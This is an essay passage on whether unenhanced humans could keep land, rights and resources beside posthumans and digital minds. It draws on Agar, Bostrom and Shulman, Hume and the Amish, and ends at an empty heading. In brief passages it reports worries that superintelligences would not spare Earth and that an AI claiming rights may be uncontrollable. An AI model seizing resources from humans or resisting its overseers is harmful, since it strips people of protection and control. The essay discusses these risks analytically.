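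Agar expects a much bigger loss. He is less worried about emergencies than about "supreme opportunities", in which a sacrifice brings a great benefit instead of preventing a disaster. Medical researchers kill monkeys to gain knowledge, but not people. Agar thinks people have this protection because nobody ranks above them, and that they would lose it when post-persons appeared. Post-persons might then use humans in lethal experiments, for which humans would be very suitable because the two are closely related. Agar assumes that post-persons would behave perfectly morally. On his view, the farmers would not be safe even with a guardian of flawless character, because such a guardian might decide that the doctors should go ahead with the experiments.

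A rival explanation is that researchers must not kill people because people can reason, which would remain true whatever other beings existed. Agar rejects this because he holds that higher-ranking kinds of beings may always use lower-ranking ones. But in all his examples the lower beings also lack the kind of reasoning that makes someone a person, so the examples cannot show whether rank or reasoning makes the difference. The farmers would still be capable of that reasoning.

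Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, agrees with Agar that post-persons are possible but doubts that humans would be worse off. Agar argues from how badly monkeys fare under humans, but humans often mistreat monkeys, whereas his post-persons never mistreat anyone. A fairer comparison would be a world in which people treated animals only as morality allows, which might mean compensating them for every harm.

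Douglas also argues that the value of post-persons' own lives could outweigh the harm to humans. In *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, Douglas (2013) adds that humans could lose some of their immunity to permissible harm without the overall distribution of that immunity getting worse. The daughter who moves to the city might gain immunity while her neighbours lose it, which helps to justify letting her go but does not protect the neighbours.

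### Status and legal rights

Even lawmakers who believe in a ranking of moral status could give farmers and posthumans the same legal rights, because courts would find status hard to measure and officials would be tempted to abuse the ranking. Lawmakers could also give different rights to moral equals. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that if somebody illegally mass-produced copies of a digital mind, the law might limit the copies' political power without denying their moral status. The farmers would need such a limit, since the city could otherwise outvote them by manufacturing voters overnight. Bostrom and Shulman also think that freedom of speech may need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities, much as campaign finance laws restrict billionaires.

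Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, describes a liberal state that makes safe genetic enhancements available to everyone, though many people refuse them out of distrust. The refusers' lives become shorter and poorer than those of enhanced people. Bognar sees no reason why they should lose any civil or political rights, since many countries already have large inequalities in health without matching inequalities in rights. Relational egalitarians, who care that citizens can deal with one another as equals, can object that the refusers would sooner or later become an underclass. That objection is a reason to doubt that equal rights would last, but not to doubt that the refusers are entitled to them.

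### Guardians for normal adults

People who wish unenhanced people well might still want to restrict their rights. States let competent adults run their own lives but appoint guardians for some people with severe cognitive impairments. In a chapter of the 2009 collection *Human Enhancement*, the philosopher Daniel Wikler asked what would follow if some people became much more intelligent and others did not. Robin Hanson, another contributor, published extracts from the chapter in "Future Incompetence", a post on his blog Overcoming Bias.

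Wikler observes that people with mild or moderate intellectual disabilities may manage well on certain farms but struggle in a city. The majority arranges city life to suit its own abilities, which makes people who can't keep up incompetent. The state takes away some of their rights to protect them from serious harm, while leaving them as much choice as it safely can. An enhanced majority could likewise arrange society to suit its own abilities, with contracts and dangers that no unenhanced human can understand. Wikler concludes that this majority would then be entitled to deprive normal adults of their rights for humanitarian reasons.

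On this reasoning, a farmer who moved to the city might need a guardian's signature to rent a flat. More seriously, the city might judge him incompetent to refuse enhancement. Doctors can already operate on a patient who is unable to decide, if the operation is in his interests. If posthuman doctors thought the same way about enhancement, they could enhance everyone in the valley through well-meant medical decisions.

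*Protecting Civil Liberties in a Cognitively Enhanced Future* replies on classical liberal grounds that competent people may restrict incompetent people's liberties for their own good, but that this gives enhanced people no authority over people of normal ability. The reply works best if competence is a fixed threshold, like Buchanan's threshold for moral status. In Wikler's example, the same person can be competent on a farm and incompetent in a city, which makes a fixed threshold difficult to defend.

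The threshold could stay fixed if it measured something that depends less on a person's surroundings, such as whether she can decide how she wants to live. English law partly does this. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an unwise decision does not by itself show that somebody lacks capacity. But the person must be able to understand the information relevant to the decision, and some posthuman contracts may be impossible to explain to a baseline human.

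A choice is normally autonomous if the person is competent, acts voluntarily and understands the relevant information. Bognar thinks people who refuse enhancement can meet these conditions even if they irrationally resist evidence, and that treating them as incompetent would be impermissibly paternalistic and would soon lead officials to coercion. This is convincing when people know what enhancement offers and don't want it. The city's minds might object that no unenhanced person can know what it offers. But then the daughter who accepts enhancement understands it no better than her father who refuses it, and the city would have to override her consent as well.

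Hanson used Wikler's argument to test paternalists, asking whether people who think their superior minds justify ruling others would accept rule by greatly enhanced minds. Some presumably would, but even they could try changing the surroundings before taking away anyone's rights. If baseline humans are incompetent in a complicated city, they could still be competent in a territory with laws, prices and hazards that they understand. This is a stronger argument for a protected domain than a preference for rural life. Wikler observes, however, that present societies recognise no right that would rule out every arrangement that disadvantages less talented people, so baseline humans would be asking for something they have not given to people with intellectual disabilities.

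### The fear of slavery and slaughter

In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi called for a treaty to ban reproductive cloning and inheritable genetic alterations. They predicted that posthumans would probably see ordinary humans as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter, and that humans might try to kill the posthumans first. They described species-altering experiments as potential weapons of mass destruction because they could lead to genocide.

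Nick Bostrom replied in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that in any human society, one group might decide to enslave or kill another. Laws and institutions guard against this, and they work even though citizens differ greatly in strength and intelligence. The tallest 90 per cent of the population could already band together and kill the shortest tenth, but they don't. Bostrom also expected a continuum of people with different enhancements, overlapping with those who had none, and doubted that there would be two separate species.

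Slavery seems unlikely on economic grounds because, as Bognar remarks, an evil mastermind would find machines cheaper than people and less likely to rebel. Killing is harder to rule out. Posthumans with no use for unenhanced people's labour may still want their land, and fear of a first strike could push either side into violence even if the posthumans felt no contempt.

Bostrom's example of tall and short people is reassuring partly because they intermarry, live in the same streets and rarely think of themselves as two peoples, and partly because short people can shoot back if attacked. A continuum of enhancement might preserve some of this mixing, but the valley and the city are already separate groups, and a border would reduce contact further. Separate territories could therefore protect the farmers' way of life while weakening one of the ordinary reasons neighbours don't kill each other.

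### Creatures who cannot resist

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but so inferior in body and mind that they could never make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. In his view, people would have a duty of humanity to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not apply to them. They could have no property of their own: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

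Hume reached this conclusion because he thought people have rules of justice because the rules are useful. Each person respects others' property and benefits when they respect his. The strong get no such benefit from restraint towards creatures who could never threaten them. If the power gap is wide enough, the farmers are in the same position as those creatures. On Hume's account, the city's minds would then owe the farmers only kindness, even if they fully agreed that the farmers are rational.

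Hume himself gave a reason to worry that the kindness might offer little protection. He thought that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had tempted the Europeans to imagine themselves in this position, and that they had then abandoned the restraints of humanity as well as justice.

Several contract theories share Hume's condition. Thomas Hobbes thought people had reason to make peace partly because even the weakest could kill the strongest. David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), derived morality from bargains that benefit every party, and accepted that beings with nothing to offer fall outside it. Shulman and Bostrom find weighting interests by bargaining power attractive in one respect, because it would prevent super-beneficiaries from claiming nearly everything. But they think it comes dangerously close to "might makes right" and gives no guidance to a strong party who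 wants to help the weak.

Such a theory could favour the city even before it became dominant. Bostrom and Shulman note that, on contractarian views, AIs that could greatly help or harm humans may deserve extra weight in the bargain. The farmers' weight would fall as the city needed them less.

Other theories ground rights in the person. Immanuel Kant held that people must never treat a rational being merely as a means. Under T. M. Scanlon's contract theory, an action is wrong if any principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected. A farmer can reasonably reject a principle that lets the city flood his home for a modest gain, even if he has no power to stop it. Rawls combined elements of both kinds of theory. He listed rough equality of power among the normal conditions in which questions of justice arise, but held that anyone with at least a minimum capacity for a sense of justice and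 a plan of life is entitled to equal justice.

### Duty or goodwill

For Kant, Scanlon and Buchanan, the posthuman city has a duty to protect the unenhanced farmers, however large the power gap, although the duty not to kill them is firmer than any duty to save them rather than a posthuman. McMahan's second threshold would weaken the duty to protect them slightly. Agar's threshold would let a large benefit to posthumans override it, so the farmers would be about as secure as laboratory animals are under today's humane laws. For Hobbes and Gauthier, the duty exists only while the farmers can help or hinder the city. For Hume, the farmers' protection depends on the city's goodwill.

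An early agreement might improve the farmers' position. If the city's minds still need the valley's consent when they promise to protect it, they will have a reason to do so that does not depend on the farmers' rank. Kant would hold them to the promise even after the farmers had become powerless. Hume thought that people keep promises, and respect property, for mutual advantage, so he could not hold the city to its promise once it had nothing to gain from the farmers' trust.

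## How much would baseline humans need, and what would it cost everyone else?

If posthumans are to promise unenhanced humans a share of the world's resources while still needing their consent, the two sides have to agree how large a share. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom argue that many digital minds could be super-beneficiaries, far better than humans at turning resources into well-being. Such minds could have a strong moral claim to nearly everything. But Shulman and Bostrom also think humans might get most of what they want from one ten-thousandth of the total.

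### Why digital minds could have stronger claims

A digital mind may need fewer resources to keep alive than a human, since it needs no food, housing or clean air. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month runs ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. The philosopher David Mathers objects in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* that they give little evidence that digital minds would need so little. Some evidence comes from the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, while the average person's share of the world's energy supply is about 2,300 watts. Hardware as efficient as the brain could run about a hundred minds on that share. But nobody has built such hardware yet, and a frugal farmer uses much less than 2,300 watts.

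Digital minds might also enjoy themselves more. Boredom and tolerance limit human pleasure because people evolved to reproduce, not to be happy. Engineers could leave those limits out, and might even create pleasures stronger than any human has felt. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an animal can lose all its future chances to reproduce in a few seconds in a fire, while no single meal or mating has nearly as much at stake, so there was more selection pressure for extreme pain than for extreme pleasure. Mathers replies that a mind that never tired of one pleasure might get stuck repeating it. That would matter a great deal if a good life needs variety, but not if pleasure is all that makes a life good.

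If well-being consists in getting what one wants, engineers could produce it by building minds with very modest wants. One of Shulman and Bostrom's examples is a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. Once it exists, such a mind would want little from the farmers. But people who want to maximise satisfied wants would threaten the valley, because they have a reason to keep building more of these minds, which takes land and energy.

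Speed, by contrast, increases how much energy a single individual can use without yielding more experience per unit of energy. A mind that runs a thousand times faster fits a thousand years of experience into one calendar year, but it needs roughly a thousand times as much computing to do so. A rich digital mind can therefore buy a thousand extra years of experience before next spring, which a rich farmer cannot do.

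Mathers criticises Shulman and Bostrom for listing copying among the routes to super-beneficiaries, since it produces more minds without making any of them more efficient. He is right that copying doesn't meet the definition, but the number of minds matters once they have to share a budget with humans.

### An income that no human could live on

Suppose a common government has 400 million a year to spend on an equal basic income for everyone in the valley and the city. A farmer needs 2,000 a year to survive and a digital mind needs 10. (These figures are illustrative.) If the 40,000 farmers were the only recipients, each would get 10,000. With the city's ten million digital minds included, everyone gets about 40, which is comfortable for a digital mind but far too little to keep a farmer alive. If the minds copy themselves until there are forty million of them, the income falls to about 10,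 which is barely enough for them to survive.

The government could drop equal payments and try to buy as much life as possible with its budget. That would be no better for the farmers, because 2,000 keeps either one farmer or 200 digital minds alive for a year.

Mathers answers that many welfare states pay disabled people extra because they need more, and few people think this is unfair to everyone else. A government could likewise pay humans more than digital minds. In the example, paying everybody exactly what they need to survive would cost 180 million, well within the budget. With 32 million digital minds, it would take the whole budget of 400 million, and with any more, somebody would get less than they need. So fairness may not require equal payments, but paying by need works only while something limits the number of minds.

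Shulman and Bostrom think people would accept limits on their own reproduction if they could reproduce as quickly as digital minds. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would ration permits or require parents to post a bond for each child's upkeep. The same rule could apply to humans and digital minds, although in practice it would constrain only digital minds.

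### Three ways to divide everything

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. Policy A gives all resources to humans, policy B gives all of them to super-beneficiaries, and policy C gives 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans.

A total utilitarian, who judges an outcome by the sum of everyone's well-being, likes B best, even if humans die out, but thinks C is about 99.99 per cent as good. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that, from an ordinary human perspective, C may be more than 90 per cent as desirable as A, because an economy of digital minds would be astronomically richer than today's.

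Both sides could therefore gain by agreeing on C before they know who will prevail. Suppose each thinks it has an even chance of getting everything. For the utilitarian, the gamble is worth about half of her ideal outcome and the agreement is worth nearly all of it. Humans would exchange an even chance of their ideal outcome for a guaranteed outcome 90 per cent as good, and would avoid the risk of extinction. The utilitarian would refuse only if she were more than 99.99 per cent sure of getting B, and even then she might prefer C in case her moral theory is wrong.

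Agreement is also easier because the two sides want different things. The farmers want one particular valley now. Bostrom and Shulman observe in their *Propositions* that total utilitarians don't care where or when well-being occurs, so their influence might mostly affect faraway galaxies in the distant future.

These percentages leave out suffering. Engineers who could build minds capable of extreme pleasure could presumably also build minds in extreme pain. Shulman and Bostrom want any consensus policy to reduce that danger, even if humans have to give something up.

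### Does one ten-thousandth give humans 90 per cent?

Shulman and Bostrom do not show how they arrived at 90 per cent. Mathers guesses that they were relying on diminishing returns, the idea that extra wealth helps very rich people little. If so, the answer depends on how quickly the returns diminish.

In the first case, the total is the Sun's output. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), the world's energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, or 2 × 10¹³ times as much. One ten-thousandth of the Sun's output is two billion times present energy use. It would give each of the eight billion or so people now alive about a quarter of the energy that all of humanity uses today.

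That sounds like plenty, but the 90 per cent claim compares it with having the whole Sun. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of resources, so that every tenfold increase adds the same amount. Going from present energy use to the whole Sun takes 13.3 tenfold steps. Humans with 0.01 per cent of the Sun's output climb 9.3 of them:

log(2 × 10⁹) ÷ log(2 × 10¹³) ≈ 9.3 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 70 per cent

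One ten-thousandth of any total is four factors of ten smaller than the total, but that gap matters less when the total spans more factors of ten. Toby Ord calculated in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) how far any civilisation starting from Earth could spread. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, nothing that leaves now can reach galaxies currently more than 16.5 billion light years away. Fewer than 5 per cent of observable galaxies lie within this limit. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott and colleagues estimated in *A Map of the Universe* (2005) that Earth's radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars.

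If each of those stars were as bright as the Sun, the total would be 34.6 steps above present energy use. Humans would get 30.6 of those steps, or 88 per cent of the possible gain. Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, but even if the average star were a twentieth as bright, the 88 per cent figure would fall by less than half a percentage point.

On the logarithmic assumption, a 0.01 per cent share never quite gives humans 90 per cent. They would need about 0.035 per cent of the reachable universe, or 4.7 per cent of the Sun's output if only the Sun were available. Super-beneficiaries would still lose almost nothing by giving up 0.035 per cent of the reachable universe.

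The result is very sensitive to the assumption. In the standard formula, well-being is (*x*^(1−η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η), where *x* is energy use as a multiple of today's and η measures how fast people become satisfied. The logarithm is the special case in which η equals 1.

| η | Value of one more unit after a person's resources double | Humans' gain from 0.01% of one Sun | Humans' gain from 0.01% of 2 × 10²¹ Suns |
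|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% of what it was | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 54% | 37% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 70% | 88% |
| 1.1 | 47% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 25% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Shulman and Bostrom's claim therefore holds if human wants are satisfied even slightly faster than the logarithm implies, but it is badly wrong if they are satisfied slightly more slowly. Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell, in *The Marginal Utility of Income* (2008), estimated η at about 1.26 from surveys of income and happiness in more than 50 countries. At that value, humans would get more than 99 per cent of the possible gain from 0.01 per cent of the Sun. But the surveys are weak evidence about increases on this scale, because they included nobody who was a billion times richer than anybody else.

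Mathers also points to a tension with Bostrom's earlier essay "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which suggested that a rich future might invent expensive new ways for humans to reach very high well-being. This is a difficulty for people who want to use them. Most of the obvious ways to turn vast amounts of energy into experience, such as thinking a million times faster, take a person outside the present human range. The farmers have ruled these out, and a fairly modest share is enough for the lives they have chosen. But if the farmer's daughter, who has not ruled them out, still draws on the human share after becoming posthuman, she could use up a great deal of it. The agreement therefore has to specify whether people like her count as human.

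Some baseline humans also have desires with no upper limit. A man who hopes to fill the galaxies with human families gains in proportion to the number of galaxies he gets. He belongs in the first row of the table, and policy C is hardly better for him than getting nothing.

### Land, heat and rank

Humans could own a large share of the universe's energy and still have too little land to live on. If they kept 0.01 per cent of each resource separately, they would have less than two square metres of Earth's land per person. The bargain makes sense only if humans may take their share in the things they value most.

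If baseline humans took the whole of Earth as their share, everyone else would give up little by most measures. Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's output and has about three-millionths of its mass, both well below 0.01 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compares leaving Earth its sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. He means this as a warning, since Arnault doesn't give strangers $77 just because he wouldn't miss it. The loss would be larger if the city's minds wanted nearby rock and metal, because Earth contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets.

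Humans could not use the rest of their share on Earth. If they used 0.01 per cent of the Sun's output there, the waste heat would make the Earth's surface about as hot as the Sun's. Even using sixty times as much energy as today, supplied from space, would warm the planet by more than half a degree through waste heat alone. Factories and computers would have to stay in orbit and send down goods and information.

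People who insist on living on Earth would therefore run out of room long before they ran out of energy. There may be many of them. A commenter on the online post *on eating the sun*, which is about dismantling the Sun, expects most people to prefer staying on Earth in their current bodies, and many of them to want children. Earth has about 1.8 hectares of land per person, including deserts and ice. Even if humanity owned other galaxies, doubling Earth's population would reduce that to 0.9 hectares.

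More resources cannot produce more rank. Under policy A, humans would own everything and nobody would rank above them, but under policy C they would be a small and relatively poor minority in a world that others run. If rank makes up more than a tenth of what a person cares about, and C takes all of it away, C cannot give her 90 per cent of what A would, however rich it makes her.

Communities like the valley reduce this loss, because people mostly compare themselves with their neighbours. The valley's best dairyman keeps that rank even after the city learns to make milk from air. A human mathematician who wants to be the first to prove a theorem is worse off. But policy A would not satisfy everyone's wish for rank either, since half of all humans would still rank below the other half.

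### Minimum shares and claims on space

Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions* includes three minimum shares for humans, listed from the one they think has the strongest case to the one with the weakest. The first is that everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life, with the option of becoming posthuman. The second is that everybody should have at least one quadrillionth (10⁻¹⁵) of the resources in the accessible universe, provided no extraterrestrials have a claim to them. The third is that present humanity as a whole should control a significant fraction of all accessible resources, perhaps 10 per cent, with ownership spread broadly.

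A quadrillionth of the total is about two million stars. If everyone alive today received that much, humans would have roughly 0.0008 per cent of the total, about a twelfth of their share under policy C. Ten per cent would be a thousand times their share under policy C. On the logarithmic assumption, 0.0008 per cent would give humans 85 per cent of the possible gain, and 10 per cent would give them 97 per cent. A total utilitarian would think the larger share takes a great deal from everyone else for what it achieves.

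The quadrillionth has one clear advantage for the farmers, because each of them would own a share individually. If humanity held its 10 per cent in common, the farmers would be 40,000 voters among billions, most of whom might have no interest in farming. But neither share reserves any particular place, so the farmers would still have to secure the valley.

*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, describes a proposal from Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) to give every living person an equal share of all unclaimed resources in space on a chosen "Inheritance Day". The shares would be permanent property that people could sell. They would provide capital, which people will need in order to have anything to trade once machines do all work better than humans. Distributing unclaimed resources should also provoke less opposition than taxing present owners. Because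 the distribution would happen only once, nobody could get more by having more children.

Without the right to sell, the farmers could not afford to pay the city to keep their river cool. With a quadrillionth each, the 40,000 of them would own about 80 billion stars. They could trade most of these for the river, the hills around it and a permanent ban on building upstream, provided the city's minds respected their titles. Peterson and colleagues propose holding most of each share in trust and releasing it gradually, because hardly anyone has managed such property and some people would make terrible early mistakes.

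Nobody has worked out how to define an equal share. People value different parts of space differently, and the method in which one person cuts the cake and the other chooses is hard to extend to eight billion people. Peterson and colleagues suggest a possible model in Poland's privatisation of state companies, which gave 27 million people vouchers for investment funds. Ord's work implies a further problem. The reachable region is shrinking, and its most distant galaxies will leave it first, so a claim to one of them is worthless unless somebody sets out soon. Funds that held a mixture of near and distant stars would also deal with this problem.

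Inheritance Day would also begin very far from policy C. It would give everything unclaimed in space to the humans alive on one date, and digital minds created later would start with only their labour. Their human owners or employers could choose to give them a large share, but would not have to. The farmers' younger children would likewise depend on what their parents had kept. If digital minds that already existed could claim shares too, they would have a strong incentive to copy themselves before that date to claim more.

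The plan would also need new law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space, and Bostrom and Shulman think governments should supplement it to reduce the risk of conflict. Most of the Solar System's resources lie beyond Earth, so an agreement that covers only Earth would leave most of them to whoever reaches them first.

### Whether to create such beings at all

Protecting unenhanced humans might take the fewest resources if posthumans were never created. As Shulman and Bostrom summarise him, Agar argued in *Humanity's End* (2010) that humans have moral reason to oppose the creation of posthumans with greater status, power or potential for well-being. Once such beings existed, humans might have to hand over their resources to them.

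Anyone who thinks creating happy lives is good will see this as an enormous waste. Agar's supporters could answer with the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On that view, it isn't wrong to decide against creating super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version of this view would give people no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. But the climate example does not refute Agar because, as Mathers points out, a person can think creating happy people is neutral without believing that an action is good only if it benefits some particular person.

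Policy C is a better reply to Agar, because his argument depends on humans losing a great deal, and under C they would become far richer than they are now. He could still object that the agreement won't hold, but he would then be arguing that super-beneficiaries would take the farmers' resources, rather than that they would deserve them.

His argument is also less convincing against people who want to transform themselves. The farmer's daughter already exists, so her happiness counts even on Narveson's view. If she could gain thousands of years of experience by becoming a digital mind, a ban would impose a large loss on her. Agar's supporters would have to show that her neighbours would lose more without the ban. They have an easier case against building minds from scratch, since nobody misses out if those minds never exist.

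### The charge of species privilege

Policy C reserves resources for humans even though digital minds could benefit more from them. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether this would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy, since people have often used such privileges to justify oppression. They propose that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of.

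As Mathers notes, this principle does not settle whether digital minds are conscious. The AI company Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that it was not sure whether its model Claude had moral status. It has since forbidden users from extreme cruelty to its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, replied to Anthropic's general approach that AIs have no feelings or rights, and that an AI that believes otherwise may be impossible to control.

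If digital minds do have equal status, whether policy C favours humans depends on how many minds there are. The city has 250 digital minds for every farmer. If the two groups split everything as in policy C, the average digital mind would get about 40 times as much as a farmer. Policy C would give farmers more than an equal share only if digital minds outnumbered them by more than 9,999 to one, which here would take about 400 million minds.

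Beyond that point the farmers need another justification. They could appeal to community, as states do when they spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital mind working as someone's assistant or adviser may have closer ties to that person than a human across the world does. They also compare humans to minorities that societies protect despite the expense, including the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. The list is reassuring about cost, but these groups have such different claims to support that we can't infer from it why humans deserve support.

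A rule that protects minds by seniority might serve the farmers better than one that protects them by species. It would let every existing mind keep enough to go on living when newer, more efficient minds appear. Digital minds would need this protection too, because an owner can delete an old one and run the latest model on the same hardware. The farmers would then be asking for something the city's older minds also want, without having to claim that humans are special.

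## What do the Amish and treaty peoples show about living beside a stronger society?

Rules that protect existing minds would help the farmers only if stronger minds obeyed them. Nobody has observed how posthumans behave, but several human communities live beside societies that could overrun them within days. The Amish of North America refuse much modern technology and are growing fast. Native American nations signed treaties that reserved land for them and then lost most of it. In the Amazon, Asia and the Pacific, about two hundred groups avoid outsiders altogether, and some may soon disappear.

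### How the Amish choose their technology

The Amish are Christians whose ancestors came to Pennsylvania from Switzerland and the Rhineland in the eighteenth century. Each congregation, or church district, follows an *Ordnung* (German for "order"), a largely unwritten set of rules about dress, work, worship and machines. Baptised members reaffirm it twice a year before communion, and the district can expel a member who persistently breaks it.

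The Ordnung allows some technology. According to Prospect's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024), church elders discuss how a new device would affect family, community and spiritual life, which leads to experiments and compromises. Many Amish people use a telephone but keep it in a shed, where it can't interrupt dinner. When mobile phones appeared, some communities tried allowing them only in buggies. Amish carpenters make furniture on an industrial scale with compressed-air tools, although their homes have no mains electricity. The New Atlantis' *Why We Need Amistics for AI* points out that communities also differ in their decisions. "Amistics" is the novelist Neal Stephenson's word for a culture's choices about which technologies to live with. In his novel *Seveneves*, every culture makes such choices, but the Amish are unusual in making them knowingly.

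The farmers in the valley would need something like an Ordnung, because the line between medicine and enhancement is hard to draw in advance. If a new drug prevents dementia but also sharpens a healthy memory, somebody has to decide whether people who take it are still baseline humans. Separate congregations could try different answers and compare the results, whereas a general law would have to settle the question for everyone at once.

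But the Amish can usually watch their neighbours use a device for years before deciding whether to allow it, and they understand what they see. An elder can tell how television changed his cousin's evenings, but he would find it much harder to judge a treatment whose effects only a posthuman can explain. The Amish can also get rid of a telephone that causes trouble, while a change to the brain may be irreversible.

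### How many have to stay

Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish people lived in North America in June 2026, about 10,000 more than a year earlier and 32 per cent more than in 2017. In the past year they founded 43 settlements, and no existing settlement dissolved. Very few outsiders join. The population grows because families have five or more children on average, and 85 per cent or more of those children join the church as young adults.

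Whether such a community survives depends on a simple product:

growth per generation = (children per woman ÷ 2) × share of children who stay

We divide by two because only about half the children are daughters, who will have the next generation. The community grows if the result is above one and shrinks if it is below one. With six children per woman and 85 per cent staying, the result is 3 × 0.85 = 2.55, so each generation is about two and a half times as large as the last.

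This agrees well with the count. If mothers are thirty on average when their children are born, 2.55 per generation means growth of about 3.2 per cent a year, the average since 2017. Five children per woman would give about 2.5 per cent, the latest year's figure. The formula leaves out children who die young and the few converts, but neither changes the result much for the Amish.

| Children per woman | Smallest share who must stay | Growth per generation if 85% stay |
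|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33% | 2.55 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.70 |
| 3 | 67% | 1.28 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.85 |
| 1.6 | impossible | 0.68 |

With six children per woman, the Amish could survive even if almost two-thirds of their children left. A community with two children per woman shrinks if anyone leaves. If, for illustration, the valley's 40,000 farmers had two children per woman and 85 per cent of each generation stayed, fewer than 8,000 farmers would be left after ten generations, or about 300 years. With six children per woman, there would be more than 400 million, and the valley would have run out of room long before. A protected domain with fixed borders therefore needs births and departures to stay roughly in balance for centuries, or a way to acquire more land.

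The Amish retention rate also depends on what the outside world offers, which at present is mostly cars, high school and a wider choice of careers. The city could offer a thousand more years of life. Nobody knows how many Amish children would turn that down, and if fewer than a third did, even six children per family would not maintain the population. The Amish who remained in Europe were never offered this, yet they gradually joined other churches, and their last congregation merged with the Mennonites in 1937. The American Amish are the branch that survived, so their record probably makes this way of life look safer than it is.

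### What the Amish depend on

The Amish are pacifists who live in a country with the world's most powerful army. They don't serve in it, though they pay income and property taxes. American courts enforce their land titles even though most Amish are reluctant to sue. Outsiders often do the legal work, including the National Committee for Amish Religious Freedom, which non-Amish supporters founded in 1967. Pepperdine Caruso Law's *Pepperdine Religious Liberty Clinic Files Amicus Brief* describes how a law school clinic argued on the committee's behalf that governments across the country had cooperated with the Amish to preserve their way of life.

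The Amish also depend on trade. Their businesses sell milk, furniture and building work to other Americans, and use the money to buy land. No law reserves any territory for them. When farmland near an old settlement becomes too expensive, some families start a new one elsewhere, and Elizabethtown College lists fertile land at reasonable prices as the first reason for these moves. This works because the Amish bid mostly against other human farmers and house builders. It would stop working if they had to bid against buyers who could earn many times as much from every hectare, as the city could.

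The Amish depend on exemptions. EBSCO's *Amish Culture* lists exemptions from the military draft, from the requirement to attend school until sixteen and from Social Security, the federal pension and insurance scheme. The Amish object to Social Security because they believe the church should look after its own members. Congress exempted self-employed Amish people in 1965, on condition that they give up the benefits. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that an Amish employer had no constitutional right to stop paying the tax for his workers. Congress extended the exemption in 1988 to Amish employers with Amish employees.

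The exemption has lasted partly because it costs little, since exempt people neither pay in nor collect benefits. The farmers could offer the city a similar arrangement for services they don't want. But the law covers only religious groups that have existed continuously since 1950 and have provided for their own dependants. A protective order with such a cut-off date would not help people who decided to live as baseline humans after most of their neighbours had accepted enhancement.

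### Waste water in Minnesota

These arrangements are harder to maintain when Amish choices may harm other people. In 2013, Fillmore County in Minnesota began to require modern septic systems for gray water, the wastewater from washing dishes, clothes and bodies. The Swartzentruber Amish, one of the strictest Amish groups, said their religion forbade this technology. They offered to filter the water through basins of wood mulch instead, as some other states allow. According to *Holy Crap* (2021), an article on land-use law, the state pollution agency rejected the offer and threatened them with fines, prosecution and eviction from their farms.

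The Amish sued in 2017 under a federal statute that protects religious land use. The county argued that a septic tank would hardly burden people who already used some rubber tyres and power tools. Outsiders easily make this mistake about the Ordnung, because a list of permitted devices looks arbitrary if they don't know the reasons for it. The trial judge did not accept the argument but still ordered the Amish to install the tanks, and the state's higher courts let the order stand.

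In 2021, the US Supreme Court sent the case back. Justice Neil Gorsuch explained in *Mast v. Fillmore County* that the statute required strict scrutiny, which means the government must prove that it has a compelling reason to enforce the rule against these particular people and that no less restrictive measure would do. The trial court ruled against the Amish again because it found the need to protect groundwater compelling. The state's Court of Appeals reversed that decision in July 2023. The main reason, quoted in Religion Clause's *County Did Not Show Compelling Interest* (2023), was that the trial judge had speculated about how harmful the water was, how much of it the Amish produced and how many households objected to the tanks. The appeal judges told the lower court to issue an order in favour of the Amish, as Los Angeles Times' *Court sides with Amish* (2023) reported.

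The outcome of the dispute depended largely on which side had the burden of proof. If the Amish had been required to show that their water was harmless, they would probably have lost, because they had no laboratories. The farmers would be in a worse position against a city that could produce a million pages of hydrology in a morning. Putting the burden of proof on the city would help them, but only if the judge could tell whether the hydrology was sound without relying on the city's experts.

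### Vaccination in New York

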